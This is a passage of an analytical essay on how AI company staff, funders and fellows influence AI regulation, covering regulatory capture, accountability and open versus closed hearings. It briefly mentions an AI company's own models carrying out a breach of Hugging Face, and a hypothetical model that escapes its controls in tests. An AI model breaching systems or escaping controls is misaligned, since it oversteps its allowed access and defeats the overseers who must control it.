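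How much an established company gains depends on the details of the law. A $2 million annual audit would cost 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20 per cent for a start-up that earns $10 million. The Illinois law mostly avoids this problem by exempting companies with revenue under $500 million, for which the same audit would cost more than 0.4 per cent of revenue.

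Wimbish and Dayen argue that OpenAI and Anthropic spend so much that they may support a slower pace because of financial trouble rather than safety, and that an agreement among the leading companies would amount to a cartel. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that J.P. Morgan's analysts expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years, and thought the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. In 2025 OpenAI earned $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion, and OpenAI did not expect positive cash flow until 2030. If companies spend mainly to keep up with one another, they could all save money by slowing down together.

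Their revenue has grown quickly since then. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, a source told Reuters. Slower AI progress could also cost the companies a great deal. The Greek news site Reporter, drawing on Reuters, said in September that Anthropic was preparing a share sale that might value it at $2 trillion, and that each new capability helps an AI company justify its next round of funding. Investors who pay such a price expect rapid progress.

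A rule that an employee supports could raise or lower the value of her shares. Suppose she owns shares worth $3 million. If a general slowdown cut their value by 20 per cent, she would lose $600,000. If a licensing rule kept out new competitors and raised their value by 10 per cent, she would gain $300,000. Her support for the slowdown would be more believable than her support for the licensing rule, because she would be supporting a slowdown against her own financial interest.

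Some critics think talk of extinction is marketing for the companies' products. thezvi replies that companies discourage their employees from discussing the subject, and that the most worried employees often resign so that they can talk. This is good evidence against an organised publicity campaign, but the companies can still profit from publicity they did not plan.

Philanthropic money can also create conflicts of interest. Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, helped organise "Pacing the Frontier". The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work. One of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, and Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The student newspaper concluded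 that the network had made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown.

The article's evidence shows that some organisers share funders and acquaintances, but not that anyone told more than a thousand engineers what to think. OpenAI's own models carried out the breach of Hugging Face that the article says the network exploited. Shared funding still matters to an official counting independent opinions, because three endorsements may be worth little more than one if the same few donors support a letter's organisers, an adviser in Congress and a research group.

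### Regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought regulatory capture was the normal result of regulation and that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". The article gives reasons to expect more capture in AI, where the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms own most of the resources.

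For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven thought that officials defer to people in the industry because of their status. The experts feared that regulatory capture would leave AI with weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

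Employees who demand stricter rules than their managers want are unlikely to weaken regulation on purpose, but they have high status and can influence the agenda. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that government-backed pacing could make the leading companies indispensable to defining AI's dangers and writing the rules against them. On this view, when staff persuade officials that the main danger is losing control of advanced models, they also persuade them that the government needs the people who build those models. This is a fair warning about future rules, but "Pacing the Frontier" did not say who should write them.

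*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. But keeping these companies away from regulators would not remove the danger of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that lawyers, teachers, media companies and the health-care industry could all lose business to AI, and might try to use a central regulator to protect themselves.

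One route to regulatory capture is to flood officials with technical information that only well-funded groups can produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and inquiries about AI, comparing the sources cited by different kinds of commenter. Businesses cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little sign that comments alone allow capture.

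This is mildly reassuring, but Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. They also excluded about 10,000 short submissions, four-fifths of them from individuals, so the comparison leaves out most members of the public who wrote in. Written comments may not change rules much either. An earlier study they cite, covering 854 federal rules, found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

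Companies can also influence officials in person. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an industry nonprofit paid for a dozen congressional aides to spend three days in Texas, where they met executives of technology companies such as Google and Nvidia. Four days after the aides returned, two House members published a draft federal law that would stop states from making new AI rules for three years. The trip did not produce the draft, which at 269 pages was too long to write in four days. But the aides, whose offices will help decide what happens to AI bills, had just met with companies that were lobbying for such a ban.

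#### Privately funded fellows

The dispute over fellowships concerns people who work inside government but are paid by outside organizations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays its fellows for one or two years of full-time work, according to an advertisement carried by Rutgers. Its early money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

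Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement "a conflict of interest" because fellows could write laws in which their funders have a stake. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports his criticism and Horizon's denial that it runs the programme to pursue particular ends. Stretton described the fellows as people the AI industry had inserted into Congress, which is imprecise because a foundation with views about AI is not an AI company. But a fellow who hopes for another grant or a job in the same network may be reluctant to disappoint the funder, even without instructions.

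Other fellowships are open to similar objections. A Politico report reposted on belfry.rip says Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave substantial support to a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress through a scientific society. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a security engineer from LinkedIn who joined Senator Ron Wyden's office. Congress depends on such people largely because it doesn't pay for enough technical staff. Banning fellows would leave many members with lobbyists as their main source of advice. Members could instead publish who pays each of their fellows and which bills that fellow works on.

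### Participation, process and results

Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, divides legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part, mainly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Throughput legitimacy, which lies between them, comes from the quality of the process, including its openness, accountability and willingness to consult. She was writing about the European Union, but her scheme also helps in judging AI staff's influence over governments.

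Staff influence leaves little room for public participation, since few citizens could have signed "Pacing the Frontier" even if they agreed with it. Defenders of staff influence usually argue that officials who listen to insiders will prevent disasters. Schmidt thinks that good results can sometimes make up for limited participation. But results are hard to judge in this case, because the public sees nothing happen whether a rule prevented a catastrophe or there was never any danger. People will therefore have to judge the rule largely by how officials made it.

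The process of making policy matters more than staff may think. In Schmidt's view, a secretive or biased process makes people doubt a policy even if it works, though a good process will not reconcile them to a bad policy. Researchers could be right about the danger, write a sensible bill and still discredit it by passing it privately to friendly aides.

Staff can also improve the process by being clear about their role. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice of policies, from an honest broker, who sets out the options and sometimes adds new ones, without recommending one. He regards advocacy as essential to democracy but objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts present their preferred policy as though science required it.

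By this standard, the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were respectable advocates, because everyone could see they wanted something. A researcher would be a stealth advocate if she told senators that tests of a model prove training must stop. The tests may show that the model escapes its controls one time in a hundred, but whether to stop training also depends on how much people value the medicines, profits and military advantages that stopping would delay, and she has no special knowledge of that.

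A single researcher would find it hard to be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. Pielke thinks committees do it better. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science, also says that brokers are more often organisations than people. The International AI Safety Report, which recommends no policies, comes close to Pielke's ideal. An evaluator who decides which test scores count as dangerous is in a more awkward position, because that choice is partly a policy decision but can look like a measurement.

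### Who must answer to whom?

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, so good intentions do not make a person accountable in this sense. The forum can be a person, such as a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament or a court. The actor must explain and justify past conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation and the consequences can be informal, but both must be possible.

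| Person | Must explain to | Can the forum ask questions? | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter signer | Nobody, outside the company | Journalists can, but the signer need not answer | Lost reputation; dismissal by the employer |
| Witness under oath | The committee holding the hearing | Yes | Prosecution for lying; public embarrassment |
| Official recruited from a company | Superiors, elected politicians and courts | Yes | Dismissal; reversal of a decision; prosecution |
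| Independent evaluator | Mainly the company that grants access | The company can; the public usually cannot | Lost access or lost contract |

A signer whose name is public has been transparent, but Bovens says that transparency alone is not accountability. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he separates accountability as a virtue, meaning responsible behaviour, from accountability as an arrangement that allows others to call someone to account. The signer's employer can question and punish her, but it will judge whether she harmed the company, not whether she gave the government good advice. Coxon's willingness to give up his shares does not fill this gap. He may have the virtue, but he was under no arrangement that made him answer to others for his posts on X.

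Accountability hardly matters for most people who sign petitions. A citizen who writes to her government exercises no public power, and making her answer for it would discourage petitions. Accountability matters more for a few senior researchers whose objections could stop their company from making a deal with the government. Few people outside the company would know they had objected.

A witness at a Senate hearing has to answer questions and can go to prison for deliberate lies, but not for bad advice. If a senator follows the witness's recommendation and the policy fails, voters can punish only the senator.

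Officials are the most accountable of the four, even those the public distrusts because they came from AI companies. Federal law makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part in a matter that affects her own shares, unless she has an exemption. Her superiors can also overrule or dismiss her. These controls weaken if she expects to return to the industry, because a future employer may reward her for decisions that nobody can show were improper. The shareholding law doesn't cover Congress, where many of the privately funded fellows work.

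Evaluators have the worst accountability arrangement, because the company they examine has the most power to question and punish them. It can respond to a harsh report by refusing access next time, and the public may never learn that a report was too lenient, even when it suffers as a result. California's plan to register AI auditors from 2029 should help. A regulator that could question evaluators and bar careless ones would help more, especially if it also assigned evaluators to companies.

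### The same power in other hands

Supporters of AI safety can check their judgement by imagining the same tactics used against safety rules.

Informing a government passes this test easily. If a thousand engineers published a letter arguing that a safety law would hand China the lead in AI, their opponents might disagree but could hardly deny their right to speak. Something similar happened on 24 July 2026, when 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, released a letter calling for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, Truthout reported. The signers were mostly companies rather than employees, so they had more money behind them, but their letter was a way of informing governments, as "Pacing the Frontier" was.

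The same standard should also apply to all privately funded education. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers congressional staff six weeks of off-the-record sessions on AI "through a market-oriented lens". Anyone who thinks Horizon's fellowships corrupt Congress should worry about this programme too. It is less intrusive, however, because its participants already work for Congress and are not placed there.

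Campaign money raises similar problems for both sides. People who were angry when Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores need to explain why it was better for an Anthropic-backed group to spend $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that Foushee sits on the five-member commission planning the House Democrats' AI policy, alongside Josh Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future endorsed although he had no primary challenger. The endorsement does not seem to have secured Gottheimer's vote, since in November he proposed mandatory government reviews of powerful models.

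This influence is hardest to justify when it blocks a lawful policy. Suppose Illinois's audit law takes effect and every qualified engineer refuses to work for an auditor, so that no company can comply and the state has to suspend the law. Supporters of the law would call this sabotage by a privileged profession. To be consistent, they would have to say something similar about engineers whose joint refusal stopped a lawful military programme.

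Staff and researchers who refuse to help a government could argue that refusing to help with harm is different from refusing to help prevent it. Most people accept this distinction in extreme cases, and few would condemn engineers who made it impossible to massacre civilians. But in ordinary disputes people disagree about which policy is harmful, so each side could use the distinction to excuse blocking the policies it opposes. The argument is strongest where people already widely agree that the government's plan is harmful, or where a court is likely to find it unlawful.

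AI staff have already used their power against a body that was supposed to put safety first. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a duty to put the company's mission of benefiting humanity above making money, but employees forced them to reinstate Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Whoever was right in that dispute, staff who gain more power will probably sometimes use it in ways that safety campaigners dislike.

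### The Senate's closed forums and the remedies

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" to teach senators about the technology. The public and press could not watch, and the Senate never published a full record. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a policy centre that promotes public participation, had objected in a letter that June, asking Schumer to publish the briefing materials, open future meetings and include people harmed by AI systems. They complain that technology executives instead got extraordinary access to senators, and that the resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards.

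Their criticism of the process is convincing. A senator who heard an executive make a false claim might not have known it was false, and outsiders who did know could not correct it. By Bovens's test, the executives had no public forum to answer to. Their argument that secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills is weaker, because Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and many bills fail after public hearings too.

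The Senate also held open hearings at the time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six of them, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, for signs that everyone had adopted the industry's idea of the public interest. Public transcripts do not prevent this, but they let researchers look for it, which nobody can do for the closed forums or for the private briefing on AI dangers that Bernie Sanders arranged in September 2026. If it was wrong for executives to speak in secret, there needs to be a justification for letting safety researchers do so.

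Public hearings would address the lack of questioning and judgement, but they would not suit an engineer whose evidence includes the design of an unreleased model. A committee could hear her in private and later publish her evidence with the secrets removed.

The easiest remedy is to disclose shareholdings. House rules already require outside witnesses to reveal certain government grants and contracts, and Congress could add shares in companies that a bill would affect. Organisers of a letter could ask signers to say whether they own such shares, without giving the amount. But a list of holdings does not show whether a rule would raise or lower their value. Disclosure would also embarrass honest people with shares while missing those who hope for a job or a grant.

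Wider representation would make it harder for one group to decide which dangers count. Hickok and Rotenberg want senators to hear from workers, teachers, parents, civil rights advocates and independent scientists. In a panel of European experts described in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 45 per cent named the lack of ways for citizens to participate as one of the most important gaps in EU policy on AI, though 55 per cent named the concentration of power in large American companies. Congress already hears from some critics of the industry. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Congress should relieve the pressure on household budgets, oversee AI companies and prevent a bailout of the industry.

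Inviting more people to a hearing gives each of them less time, and a teacher with five minutes cannot test an engineer's claims. The residents who reviewed gene-splicing research for Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 had four months. A similar panel could consider how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, a question engineers have no special authority to answer.

Public technical expertise would do the most to reduce the government's dependence on insiders, because officials could then check what staff and managers tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend building up this expertise in both government and civil society, along with independent funding. The government would still depend partly on the industry, since many of the people it hired would come from AI companies, own shares in them or hope to return to them. Recruiting enough experts would also take years, whereas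 the new Congress could require disclosures and open its hearings as soon as it meets in January.
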